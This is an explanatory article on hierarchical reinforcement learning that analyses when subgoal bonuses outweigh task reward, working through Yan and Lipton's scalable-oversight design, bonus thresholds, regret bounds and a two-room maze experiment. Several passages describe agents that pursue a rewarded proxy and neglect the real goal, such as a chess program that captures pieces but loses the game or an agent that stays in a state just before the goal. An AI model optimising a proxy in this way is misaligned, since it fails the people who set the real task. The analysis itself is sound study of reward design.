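# Whether Subgoal Rewards Can Dominate the Task Reward in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning

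## How a hierarchical agent is rewarded

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels. One level picks intermediate goals, called subgoals, and another picks the individual actions meant to reach them. Researchers have developed the idea since the early 1990s, mostly for long tasks such as navigation, robot control and video games. To give the lower level something to learn from, designers usually reward it for reaching its subgoals. This reward may not match the reward for the whole task, and how much the two can differ depends first on which level receives which reward.

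### The task as a decision process

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the agent's aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

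In a simple example, a robot has to cross several rooms to reach an exit. Its state is the square it occupies, and its actions are moves in four directions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the exit adds 50. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the exit, and the return is the total reward over the episode. A robot that gets out in 20 steps has a return of 50 − 20 = 30.

Many algorithms discount the return, which means that later rewards count for less:

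G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later is multiplied by about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it also changes which behavior earns the highest return. An exercise in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook describes a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement however long it trains, because every escape, fast or slow, has a return of exactly 1.

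Here, the task reward r represents what the designer wants from the whole task. The subgoal reward, or bonus, is any extra reward the designer gives the agent for reaching an intermediate state.

Designers add such bonuses because long tasks with rare rewards are hard to learn. A robot rewarded only at the exit may wander for a very long time without any sign of which moves were good. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) cites this difficulty as a reason for both extra rewards and hierarchical methods. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) shows that extra rewards can greatly reduce computation even on a 4 × 4 grid with two compulsory checkpoints. A planning algorithm needs 8 sweeps over the states to find a route if only the end is rewarded, but 3 if the checkpoints are rewarded too.

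### Who chooses and who acts

A hierarchical agent has two policies. The high-level policy uses the state to choose a subgoal, such as moving the robot to the north doorway. The low-level policy then chooses the robot's moves until it reaches the doorway or a fixed number of steps has passed. This period is called a subtask (some papers call it a sub-MDP or an option). When it ends, the high-level policy chooses again. If each subtask lasts 20 steps, a 400-step task requires 20 high-level decisions.

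The high-level policy often picks an abstract action instead of a specific state. A goal function, which the designer supplies or the agent learns, then translates that action into the state the low-level policy must reach. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) give the example of a program that writes an argumentative essay. The high-level action is "add an argument using X", and the goal state is the essay so far with that argument included. The low-level policy has a limited number of words to reach that state, and it can earn task reward along the way for clear structure and good diction.

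For the high-level policy the usual pay is task reward. Its reward for choosing a subgoal is whatever task reward the low-level policy collects before the subtask ends. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, write this as the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) R_τ

where τ is the number of steps that the subtask takes. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise credits the high level with the task reward that accumulates during the subtask. There are exceptions. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025), for instance, adds a weighted term that favours subgoals within easy reach, so the high level too can have reasons of its own.

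### Three payment arrangements

Designs differ more in how they reward the low level. The oldest arrangement rewards it only for reaching subgoals. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* traces this to feudal learning, in which "managers" set tasks for "workers", and calls the principle reward hiding, under which the worker is rewarded for satisfying the command and does not observe the task reward. *MGHRL* (2019), a method for simulated robot arms, is a clear example. Its low-level policy gets a reward of 0 when it reaches the subgoal and −1 otherwise, within a fixed number of attempts, regardless of whether the task succeeds.

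The form of the subgoal reward also matters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) lists the forms in use: a reward for being close to the subgoal, a reward for progress in a given direction, or a penalty for every action that does not immediately reach the subgoal. The penalty depends only on time, so it favours the fastest route. If a robot's task reward included a penalty for scraping the walls, a low-level policy trained only on the subgoal penalty would still scrape them whenever that saved a step.

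A second arrangement lets the low-level policy keep the task reward and adds a bonus to it, a choice that *Hieros* (2023) describes as common. In Yan and Lipton's version the low level earns

r(s, a) + κ, if this is the last step of the subtask and it ends on the subgoal

and plain r(s, a) on every other step. The scaling constant κ sets the exchange rate between the subgoal and the task, and Yan and Lipton choose it high enough that the best low-level policy reaches its subgoal with certainty. The high-level policy receives the task reward from the subtask and no share of κ.

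Some papers apply the weight to the task reward instead. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the low level receives the subgoal reward plus ζ times the task reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so a small ζ is equivalent to a large κ (κ = 1/ζ, if the subgoal reward is 1). Using only the subgoal reward corresponds to ζ = 0, or to κ growing without limit, so the first two arrangements are points on one scale. In that paper's experiment, learning converged faster with some task reward in the mixture than with none, but this does not show how the mixture affects the final task return. Klissarov and colleagues report some evidence on the benefits of including the task reward, from 2023 work which found that low-level policies trained with regard for it are much more useful for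 planning than policies trained without it. They also point out that nobody has yet examined the trade-offs thoroughly.

In the third arrangement, a single agent receives the sum of both rewards. This agent need not have two levels, but much of the theory of subgoal rewards concerns this case, and it is the easiest to build. Zhai and colleagues tried it on a small game of Pacman, in which the agent must eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it. The agent received 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 training episodes, it won 0.6% of games with no reward for food, 78.0% with a reward of 1 per pellet, and 93.6% with a reward of 10 per pellet. By 2,500 episodes, the win rates had almost converged, at 96.0%, 98.4% and 97.9%. The food reward made learning much faster but improved final performance very little, and in this game even a pellet reward as large as the reward for winning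 did no visible harm.

*Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) describes a hybrid. A manager picks the type of action, and sub-policies fill in details such as where to click. The total reward is the manager's reward plus a weighted reward for the sub-policies, minus penalties for things like idle or repeated steps. The manager's reward comes from matching a reference sequence of actions.

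### Domination within a subtask and domination of the plan

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning. They warn that if it were also rewarded for subgoals such as capturing pieces, "the agent might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal", for instance by taking pieces but losing the game. In a later chapter, they repeat the point for designers who want to add subgoal rewards because the task reward is rare, and recommend instead giving the agent an initial guess at the long-run value of each state.

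The warning fits the third arrangement best, because the chess program receives all its rewards in a single signal. If only the low level receives the bonus, the high-level policy is not directly rewarded for choosing captures over checkmate. The low-level policy may still use too many resources pursuing its assigned subgoal, but that is a different problem, which the chess example does not illustrate.

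Domination within a subtask means that the subgoal reward makes the low-level policy give up more task reward than reaching the subgoal is worth. This can happen even when the subgoal is the right one. For example, a courier who will get a €100 bonus for delivering a parcel by noon might spend €40 of the firm's money on a taxi to arrive on time, even though a late delivery would cost the firm only €10.

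The robot can make the same mistake. Suppose a quick route to the north doorway takes 4 steps and works nine times in ten, but otherwise leaves the robot in a side room, 30 steps out of its way. A careful route takes 14 steps and never fails. The careful route takes 10 extra steps to save an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the quick route is better for the task as a whole by 7. But for a low-level policy that receives a bonus of κ for reaching the doorway, the 10 extra steps bring an average gain of 0.1κ, so it switches to the careful route once κ exceeds 100. Whether a bonus dominates depends on the available routes as well as its size. Reaching the doorway is worth only 30, so any κ above 30 overstates its value, but between 30 and 100 this does no harm because the low-level policy still takes the quick route.

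*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a starker example. An agent in a room with two exits can always reach the exit it chooses, but this takes half the episode. It can also take a shortcut that gets it out in two steps, through one of the exits at random. The best policy takes the shortcut and loses only a few steps' worth of return. An agent that always goes to its chosen exit reaches its subgoal every time but performs badly on the task.

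Subgoal rewards dominate the plan when they, rather than the task return, determine which subgoals the agent pursues or whether it ever finishes the task. For example, a doctoral student who is praised for every book read may keep reading and never write the thesis, even if the reading itself is worthwhile. In the Pacman experiment, Zhai and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for every step on which the ghost had not caught the agent. The agent then focused on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and after 2,500 episodes it won 12.9% of its games, compared with 98.4% for the same design without the survival reward.

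A subgoal reward can dominate the task reward even when it is much smaller. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task in which the goal carries a large reward but the agent can reach it only rarely. A reward one-twentieth as large for the state just before the goal is enough to keep the agent in that state permanently. Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly are especially likely to cause this problem.

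The two faults call for different tests. To test for domination within a subtask, researchers can hold the subgoal and starting state fixed and compare low-level policies by the task reward they collect plus the value of the state where they leave the agent. How often the policies reach the subgoal is a poor measure, since the robot on the careful route reaches it every time. To test for domination of the plan, researchers can hold the low-level policies fixed, run whole episodes, and check which subgoals the agent chooses, whether it finishes the task, and how its task return compares with that of the best plan the same policies could carry out. Separate reward functions for the two levels, such as those in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), make these tests easier.

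Overall task return cannot replace the two tests, because a low return does not show which level is at fault. Solving each subtask well also does not guarantee a good policy for the whole task. MAXQ, an early hierarchical method that The Gradient describes, solves each subtask as well as possible without considering its context, and the resulting policy can be far from the best one for the task.

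## Setting the subgoal reward high enough that subgoals are always reached

Yan and Lipton use a large subgoal reward to make each subtask end in the state that the high-level policy planned for, so that the subtasks fit together more easily. They train the parts of a task separately to make human supervision easier, because they assume that a person can reliably judge the outline of an essay, or one argument in it, but not the whole essay at once. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already described an agent that delegates to sub-agents and rewards them for completing what it asked. A footnote there warned that the sub-agents might take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals. In Yan and Lipton's design, how far that can happen depends largely on the scaling constant κ.

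### The design step by step

An episode consists of H_h subtasks of H_l steps each, so it lasts H_h·H_l steps. The agent receives a task reward between 0 and 1 at every step. With 5 subtasks of 10 steps, for example, it can receive at most 10 per subtask and 50 per episode.

The low-level policy also receives κ once per subtask, but only if it is on its subgoal at the last step. In Yan and Lipton's example maze, the subgoals are doors and the robot can stand still, so if it reaches its door early, it can wait there.

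The design assumes that every subgoal is reachable, meaning that for each subtask at least one available low-level policy ends on the subgoal with probability 1. Yan and Lipton defend this assumption by noting that people often know which intermediate goals are feasible, as when they outline an essay's arguments and then fill them in. The assumption is reasonable for a maze with reliable controls, but it fails for a robot whose motor has even a small chance of breaking down at any step.

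Given this assumption, Yan and Lipton state that there is a constant C with the following property. Every policy that maximises

(expected task reward in the subtask) + C × (probability of ending on the subgoal)

ends on the subgoal with certainty. This defines what they call the optimal low-level policy, which is the one that earns the most task reward among all policies that always arrive. Raising the constant above C does not change which policy is best. An extra 50 on the bonus adds 50 to the score of a policy that always arrives, and less than 50 to the score of any policy that sometimes misses.

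They then set the bonus to

κ = max(2·H_h·H_l, C)

### Why the formula has two terms

Ideally, the low-level policy's final reward would equal the value of the state where it ends, which is the task reward the agent can expect from then on. The agent does not know these values while it is still learning, so it gets a bonus for ending on the subgoal instead. A bonus of 2·H_h·H_l is large enough to cover the worst case.

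An agent that misses a subgoal may lose all the task reward left in the episode, which is at most H_h·H_l. During learning, the high-level policy also plans with optimistic estimates of future reward, and when the agent lands in an unplanned state, the error in these estimates can add at most another H_h·H_l to the bound. Together, the two effects add at most 2·H_h·H_l times the probability of a miss. If κ is at least 2·H_h·H_l, a miss reduces the low-level policy's reward by at least as much as it reduces the task reward.

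C has a different purpose, which is to make it certain where each subtask ends. Low-level policies change as they learn, so the state in which a given subtask ends also changes. A high-level policy that estimated these outcomes from experience would rely on outdated estimates. Yan and Lipton avoid this by having the high-level policy plan as though every subtask ended at its subgoal, which becomes accurate once the low-level policies have learned to reach their subgoals every time. This advantage is part of the reason their method has a guarantee.

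The drawback is that κ combines a requirement and a preference in a single number. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, object to this in general because it erases the distinction between what a task requires and what is merely desirable. Reaching the subgoal becomes a strict requirement only if κ is so large that no amount of task reward can compensate for any chance of missing it.

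### How large C has to be

Suppose one policy always reaches the subgoal, and another earns Δ more task reward but reaches it with probability p. Compared with the reliable policy, the second gains Δ and loses κ(1 − p) in expected bonus. The low-level agent therefore rejects it only if

κ(1 − p) > Δ, or κ > Δ/(1 − p)

If the reliable policy is the best of those that always arrive, C has to exceed this ratio for every policy that sometimes misses.

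In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the largest such ratio is finite if the low-level policy can choose freely in every state and at every step. This is because there are then finitely many deterministic policies, and any randomised policy is equivalent to a random choice among them. Similar results exist for penalties. For example, *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that any large enough penalty yields controllers that are both safe and optimal.

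The size of C depends mostly on how random the effects of actions are. If actions always have the same effects, a deterministic policy either always reaches the subgoal or never does, so 1 − p is 0 or 1 and the ratio cannot exceed H_l. In that case 2·H_h·H_l is already more than enough, and C does not affect the formula. Because Δ is at most H_l, C can exceed 2·H_h·H_l only if some policy misses the subgoal with probability below 1/(2·H_h), which is 10% for an episode with five subtasks.

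The trade-off also exists only if the agent can lose task reward by making sure it reaches the subgoal. Drappo, Robert and colleagues assume in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* that task reward is rare. If a subtask contains no task reward, Δ is 0 for every policy, and any positive bonus makes it optimal to reach the subgoal with certainty. Yan and Lipton point out that the trade-off arises because they allow the agent to earn task reward along the way.

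Yan and Lipton's algorithm takes C as given, but finding it is difficult. One can calculate a safe upper limit from q, the smallest nonzero probability with which any action leads to any state. If a deterministic policy can miss the subgoal, it does so with probability at least q^H_l, because at least one sequence of H_l transitions misses it. A C slightly above H_l/q^H_l is therefore always enough. With q = 0.1 and 10 steps, this limit is 100 billion, which is too large to be useful as a reward for a learning algorithm. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive a more refined threshold of the same form for penalties on unsafe states, but computing it directly requires knowing the environment's dynamics.

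A designer also cannot determine from experience alone whether the bonus is high enough. Suppose a policy earns 6 more than the reliable one and has reached its subgoal in all of 1,000 trials. A policy with a true miss rate of 0.1% would do this more than a third of the time, and the bonus would have to exceed 6,000 for the reliable policy to score higher. If the miss rate were 0.01%, the bonus would have to exceed 60,000. Further trials without a miss lower the plausible miss rate, which raises the required bonus. Voloshin and colleagues describe a related obstacle for tasks specified in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach this state". One cannot verify such requirements, even with unlimited data from a simulator, unless one already knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

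### What a bonus below C achieves

A designer who does not know C can still limit how often the agent misses. Let p be the arrival probability of the policy that is best under the bonus κ. This policy scores at most H_l + κp, since it cannot earn more than H_l in task reward. It must also score at least as much as a policy that always arrives, which gets at least κ. So

H_l + κp ≥ κ, and therefore 1 − p ≤ H_l/κ

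The chance of a miss is at most H_l/κ, and this bound does not require C. Setting κ = 2·H_h·H_l makes the bound 1/(2·H_h) per subtask, so an episode has at most half a miss on average. This holds for the best low-level policies, not for policies still in training. Yan and Lipton prove a bound that also shrinks as 1/κ for a version of their method that learns from human preferences.

These occasional misses do not make the agent worse at the whole task than one that always reaches its subgoals. The low-level agent leaves the reliable route only if it gains at least κ(1 − p) in extra task reward. If κ is at least the most task reward that a miss can lose later on, this gain covers the expected loss. A bonus of 2·H_h·H_l is more than enough, since a miss can lose at most H_h·H_l. Once learning is complete, C is therefore not needed to protect the task return. It makes the outcome of each subtask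 certain, which can sacrifice a lot of task reward.

### A subtask with two routes

Take an episode of 5 subtasks with 10 steps each, so that 2·H_h·H_l = 100. In the first subtask, the low-level policy can choose between two routes:

- Route A earns 2 in task reward and always reaches the subgoal.
- Route B earns 8 and reaches the subgoal with probability 0.99.

Route B earns 6 more than route A but misses the subgoal 1% of the time, so the routes tie at κ = 6/0.01 = 600, where both score 602. With κ = 100, route A scores 2 + 100 = 102 and route B scores 8 + 99 = 107, so the agent takes B. With κ = 1,000, route A scores 1,002 and route B scores 998, so the agent takes A. Yan and Lipton's formula requires a bonus just above 600, so the agent takes route A.

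For the task as a whole, this is the wrong choice. The agent can earn at most 40 in the four remaining subtasks, so even if a miss wiped out all of this, a 1% chance of a miss would lose only 0.4 on average. Route B earns 6 more, so avoiding the risk lowers the agent's expected return by at least 5.6. Here the subgoal reward dominates the task reward within a single subtask.

Changing the reliability of route B makes the problem clearer:

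| Chance that route B misses | Bonus above which the agent takes A | Most that the risk can cost later, on average | Least that the agent loses by taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 600 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 0.04 | 5.96 |

A designer who wants to guarantee that the agent always reaches its subgoals needs a larger bonus when missing a subgoal would matter less.

The row for 10% shows that C is not the only source of trouble. The threshold there is only 60, so a bonus of 100 makes the agent take route A and lose at least 2. The bonus is set for the worst case, but a miss after the first subtask loses the agent at most 40, and possibly much less. If a miss lost it only 1, a bonus of 100 would overstate the importance of reaching the subgoal a hundredfold. Keeping κ at 2·H_h·H_l guarantees that the agent does at least as well as one that always takes the best reliable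 route, but the agent may still pass up better routes.

How often real tasks resemble this example is an open question. Yan and Lipton ran no experiments, and their essay and maze examples don't include the numbers needed to calculate C. But the example requires only a high-reward route that occasionally fails without ruining the rest of the task, and these conditions are not unusual.

### The regret guarantee

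Yan and Lipton's main result is about regret, the return that an agent loses while learning compared with a stated best policy. Their comparison policy always reaches its subgoals. Among the low-level policies that do so, it uses those that earn the most, and at the high level it chooses the best subgoals given those low-level policies. If V* is the expected return of this hierarchy and V_k is that of the learning agent's policies in episode k, the regret after K episodes is the sum of V* − V_k over those episodes.

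The theorem states that, with high probability,

regret ≤ Õ( sum over distinct subtasks of [ R(N) + H_h·H_l·√N ] )

N is the number of times the agent has attempted a given subtask, and R(N) is an upper bound on the low-level learner's regret within that subtask after N attempts. Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Subtasks with the same structure, such as crossing two identical rooms, count as one.

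The agent's total regret is at most the sum of its regrets in the separate subtasks, plus a term for random variation. Yan and Lipton stress that these regrets add rather than multiply, because researchers who had earlier studied supervising agents piece by piece worried that they would multiply. If the agent uses UCB-VI, a standard learning algorithm, in each subtask, the bound on total regret grows in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes. The bound on average regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√K, so it halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The agent also needs feedback only on its low-level behaviour, because the subtask scores add up to the episode's score.

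κ enters the proof through the algorithm's estimate of a subtask's potential. The algorithm starts with the average task reward so far, adds a margin for what it may still learn, and subtracts κ times the share of attempts that missed the subgoal. The subtraction is valid because the margin already allows for misses, each weighted by κ. But the observed number of misses varies by chance, typically by an amount proportional to √N, and this variation is multiplied by κ, so the proof has a term of κ√N for each subtask.

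The final theorem has H_h·H_l·√N in its place. To get this, Yan and Lipton assume within the proof that C is of order H_h·H_l, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed multiple of the episode's length, but the theorem as stated does not include this condition. In the example with two routes, C is 12 times H_h·H_l if route B misses 1% of the time, and 120 times if it misses 0.1% of the time. The ratio has no upper limit, because the miss rate can be arbitrarily small while the episode stays at 50 steps. Without the assumption, the theorem should have κ√N instead of H_h·H_l·√N.

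The κ√N term contributes κ/√N to the average regret per attempt, so if κ rises from 100 to 600, the agent needs 36 times as many attempts to bring this contribution down to the same level. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training in a small grid world.

κ should probably appear in R(N) as well. The low-level learner's regret includes missed bonuses, but the UCB-VI formula that Yan and Lipton insert, H_l^(3/2)·√(number of states × number of actions × N), is for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With the bonus, the last step can earn up to κ + 1. Dividing all the rewards by κ + 1 would bring them into the permitted range, but the resulting bound then has to be multiplied by κ + 1 again. The growth with √K survives this correction, so the agent still approaches the comparison policy eventually. It may just take far longer than the published formula suggests.

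### Why regret does not count the loss

An agent that always takes route A has no regret, because V* comes from route A. Suppose all five subtasks offer the same two routes. The comparison policy earns 2 in each, for a total of 10 out of a possible 50. An agent that always takes route B earns at least 39.2 on average, even if a single miss wipes out all later reward. Its regret against the comparison policy is −29.2 per episode. By this measure, an agent that learns to take route A has learned perfectly, although it earns only about a quarter of what it could by taking route B.

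The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the agent approaches the best hierarchy that always reaches its subgoals. Yan and Lipton acknowledge a related limit, that the learned policy is only as good as the goal function. They suggest giving the agent several candidate goal functions and letting it learn by trial which yields the highest return. This could help if one candidate set subgoals that the high-reward routes always reach. However, the algorithm would still judge each candidate by the return of policies that always reach their subgoals, so a slightly unreliable route would not be counted under any of them.

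Measuring the loss requires comparison with a different policy that can choose any low-level behaviour and receives only task reward. This policy is harder to compute, and the algorithm's guarantee does not cover it.

### Policies for which no C exists

The argument that C is finite depends on the low-level policy being able to choose any action in any state at any step. Practical policies have less freedom. They often have a limited number of parameters, and changing one affects behaviour in many situations at once. In that case C may not exist, even if the reachability assumption holds.

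Suppose a subtask has two steps, and at each step a robot can take a shortcut worth 0.5 in task reward. The robot misses the subgoal only if it takes both shortcuts. Its sensors cannot tell the two steps apart, so its policy has a single parameter x, the probability of taking the shortcut at each step. Its expected task reward is x, and it reaches the subgoal with probability 1 − x². It can reach the subgoal with certainty by choosing x = 0, so the subtask satisfies the reachability assumption.

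With a bonus of κ, the robot's score is

x + κ(1 − x²)

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2κx, so for any κ of at least 0.5 the best setting is x = 1/(2κ), which is never 0. With κ = 100 the robot takes each shortcut with probability 0.005 and misses once in 40,000 attempts, and with κ = 1,000 it misses once in 4 million. The threshold formula gives the same result. A policy with setting x earns x more than one with x = 0 and misses with probability x², so the bonus must exceed x/x² = 1/x to make x = 0 the better choice. This threshold grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no constant bonus is high enough for every x.

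If the robot could tell the two steps apart, it would take exactly one shortcut, earn 0.5 and always arrive. Any bonus above 0.5 would make this its best policy. C is missing because of the restriction on the policy, not because of any danger in the environment.

A miss rate of one in 40,000 hardly matters in practice, so the absence of C is mainly a problem for the proof. The effect on task reward is larger. If a miss reduces later reward by 2, task reward is highest at x = 0.25, where the robot gains a net 0.125 over never taking a shortcut. With κ = 100, it gains only about 0.005, which is 96% less, and is still not certain to reach the subgoal.

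### When certain arrival is impossible

In many tasks no policy reaches the subgoal every time. As the bonus κ grows without bound, the agent then comes to maximise its chance of arriving and uses task reward only to break ties. If the highest possible arrival probability is p*, the threshold becomes Δ/(p* − p), and only above it does the agent reject a policy that earns Δ more task reward but arrives with probability p. For example, suppose one route earns nothing and arrives 90% of the time, while another earns 8 and arrives 89% of the time. If κ exceeds 800, the agent takes the first route, giving up a task reward of 8 to raise its chance of arriving by one percentage point.

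Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied the same situation with costs and penalties in place of rewards and bonuses. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. They proved that, in a finite problem, there is a finite penalty above which the best policies first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise the expected cost of the successful attempts. In one of their examples, a risky action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of 4 for failing, both have an expected cost of 3, so an agent that minimises expected total cost has no reason to prefer the safe one. The threshold formula gives the same penalty, since the safe action costs 2 more and raises the probability of success by 0.5, and 2/0.5 = 4.

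Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, but wrote that a suitable value is usually easy to guess. In their experiments on two sets of planning problems, a penalty of 500 produced policies that were also best under the rule that puts the probability of success first. Finding these policies with the penalty was at least ten times faster than finding them with that rule. A very large constant can therefore be a practical shortcut for designers who want to put reaching the subgoal before everything else.

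Whether a subgoal should be reached at any cost depends on how bad failure would be, and Kolobov and colleagues contrast two cases. A climber on Everest may reasonably put survival above any saving in cost. Someone travelling to a concert can choose between an expensive private jet that almost certainly arrives on time and a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the rational choice. A bonus above C puts reaching every subgoal above any saving in cost, even when missing the subgoal would do little harm.

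If even the best low-level policy sometimes misses a subgoal, Yan and Lipton's regret theorem no longer applies. The high-level policy still plans as though every subtask ends at its subgoal, which never becomes true. Subtracting κ for each observed miss can also do harm. Suppose the best low-level policy misses a subgoal 10% of the time and κ is 600. After enough attempts, the algorithm's estimate for this subtask is about 60 too low, although an episode can earn at most 50. The high-level policy would then prefer any subgoal the agent can always reach, even one that leads to no task reward.

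## How the size of the bonus changes behaviour on the way to a subgoal

A subgoal reward can change what the agent does even when every route reaches the subgoal. Routes differ in length and in the task reward the agent gains or loses along the way, and the size of the bonus helps determine which difference matters more. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) isolated this effect in a small maze by changing only the bonus.

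### Keeping the task reward inside the subtask

To plan ahead, their agent learns an option for each subgoal, which is a low-level policy paired with a rule for when to stop following it. It then learns a model that predicts how much task reward the option will collect and where the agent will end up. With this model, the agent can evaluate a whole walk to the hallway in one calculation instead of step by step.

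Most earlier designs ignored the task reward when training options, for example by charging for every step, which teaches the low-level policy the shortest path. In a reward-respecting subtask, the low-level policy instead maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1) R_K + γ^(K−1) z(S_K)

Here R₁ to R_K are the task rewards along the way, K is the step at which the policy stops, S_K is the state where it stops, and z is the stopping value. Sutton and colleagues define the stopping value for subtask i as

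zⁱ(s) = w·x(s) − w_i x_i(s) + w̄ⁱ x_i(s)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x(s) is a list of features, which are numbers that describe state s. One feature might be 1 if the agent is in the hallway and 0 otherwise.
- w is a list of learned weights, one per feature. The weighted sum w·x(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value, meaning the task reward it expects from there on.
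- x_i(s) is the feature that the subtask aims for, and w_i is its ordinary weight.
- w̄ⁱ is the bonus weight, which takes the place of w_i.

The stopping value is the estimated value of the state plus a bonus of (w̄ⁱ − w_i)x_i(s). The low-level policy stops once the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

Sutton and colleagues set the bonus weight to one of the higher values that w_i takes over time. A place's value can change as the agent learns, and they want the agent to have a good route ready for when the place becomes valuable. With no bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the whole task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

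Yan and Lipton set their bonus for the worst case because the agent does not yet know the values of states. Sutton and colleagues instead use the agent's estimates of those values, despite their errors, and make the estimates somewhat optimistic.

In this design, the bonus affects which low-level policy the agent learns. The model of the resulting option includes only task reward, so the agent doesn't count the bonus when it compares plans.

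### Four bonus weights in a two-room maze

The maze has 72 cells in two rooms, with a start in one room, a goal in the other, and a hallway cell between them. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A field of penalty cells lies between the start and the hallway, and each step into one gives a reward of −1. All other steps give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best route goes around the field and reaches the goal on the 18th step, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

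The subgoal is the hallway, whose feature is 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else, so the stopping value there equals the bonus weight. On the best route, the agent reaches the hallway after 12 steps and the goal 6 steps later, so the hallway's true value is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. A bonus weight of 1 overstates this by about 5%, while weights of 10 and 100 overstate it roughly 10 and 100 times. A weight of 0.1 is well below the true value but still above the agent's estimate of zero when it learned these options.

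Sutton and colleagues trained one option with each weight, then measured how many planning calculations the agent needed to bring its estimate for the start state close to the best return.

| Bonus weight | Path the agent learned | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Around the field; in the second room, more towards the goal than back to the hallway | Fastest at first, slower later on |
| 1 | Around the field | Much faster than with a shortest-path option |
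| 10 | Between the detour and the shortest path | Still faster than with a shortest-path option |
| 100 | The shortest path, through the field | About as slow as with a shortest-path option |

At a weight of 100, the agent crosses the costly field. Its objective still includes the task reward, but the result is close to that of a design that leaves the task reward out. The experiment is a clean test of whether the subgoal reward can dominate the task reward within a subtask, because the maze, the start and the subgoal are the same at every weight.

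In the main comparison between reward-respecting and shortest-path options, planning eventually found the best policy with either, so the oversized bonus did not ruin the final plan. The planner could also choose single moves, so it could leave a bad option unused. But planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with no options. Sutton and colleagues suggest this may be because every extra option adds a calculation for each state, and because a path through the field is rarely part of a good route.

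Yan and Lipton's high-level policy lacks this option because it can choose only among subgoals. If the low level crosses the field whenever the high level picks the hallway, the agent incurs the penalty for crossing unless another choice of subgoals leads around the field.

The problem was milder with a weight of 0.1. Sutton and colleagues think planning was fast at first because the option was already close to the best policy for the whole task. But in the second room the option no longer concentrated on the hallway, and planning later slowed down.

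### When the short route wins

A worked example shows why the bonus has to be so large before the agent crosses the field. Suppose an agent can reach a subgoal in two ways:

- The short route takes 8 steps and passes through three cells that cost 1 each.
- The long route takes 12 steps and costs nothing.

The agent receives a bonus B on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. Ignoring the slight discount on the costs, the short route is worth 0.99⁸B − 3 and the long route is worth 0.99¹²B. The agent takes the short route if

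B > 3 / (0.99⁸ − 0.99¹²) ≈ 3 / 0.0364 ≈ 82

Arriving four steps sooner adds only 3.6% of the bonus B, so the agent accepts the penalty of 3 for crossing the field only when B is large. With B = 10, arriving sooner would add 0.36, so the agent takes the long route. With B = 100, it would add 3.64, so the agent crosses the field. If the subgoal is worth only 1 to the task, the agent has then taken a penalty of 3 for an early arrival worth less than 0.04.

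Both routes always reach the subgoal, so any positive bonus exceeds the threshold C that makes arrival certain. In this case, a larger bonus makes the agent reach the subgoal sooner.

The effect depends on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent takes the short route once the bonus exceeds about 757. Without discounting, no bonus is large enough, because both routes earn the same bonus and only the short one carries a penalty. Yan and Lipton's design does not discount and gives no advantage to an agent that arrives early, so the agent has no reason to accept the penalty to collect the bonus sooner. That reason would return if a designer used a bonus of 100 from their formula in an agent that discounts and stops on arrival.

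The threshold also depends on where the agent starts. If the short route crossed one penalty cell instead of three, a bonus of about 27 would be enough. An agent that starts inside the field may cross the same number of penalty cells whichever way it leaves, in which case any positive bonus favours the side nearer the hallway. This may explain why a weight of 10 produced intermediate behaviour in the two-room maze instead of a complete switch.

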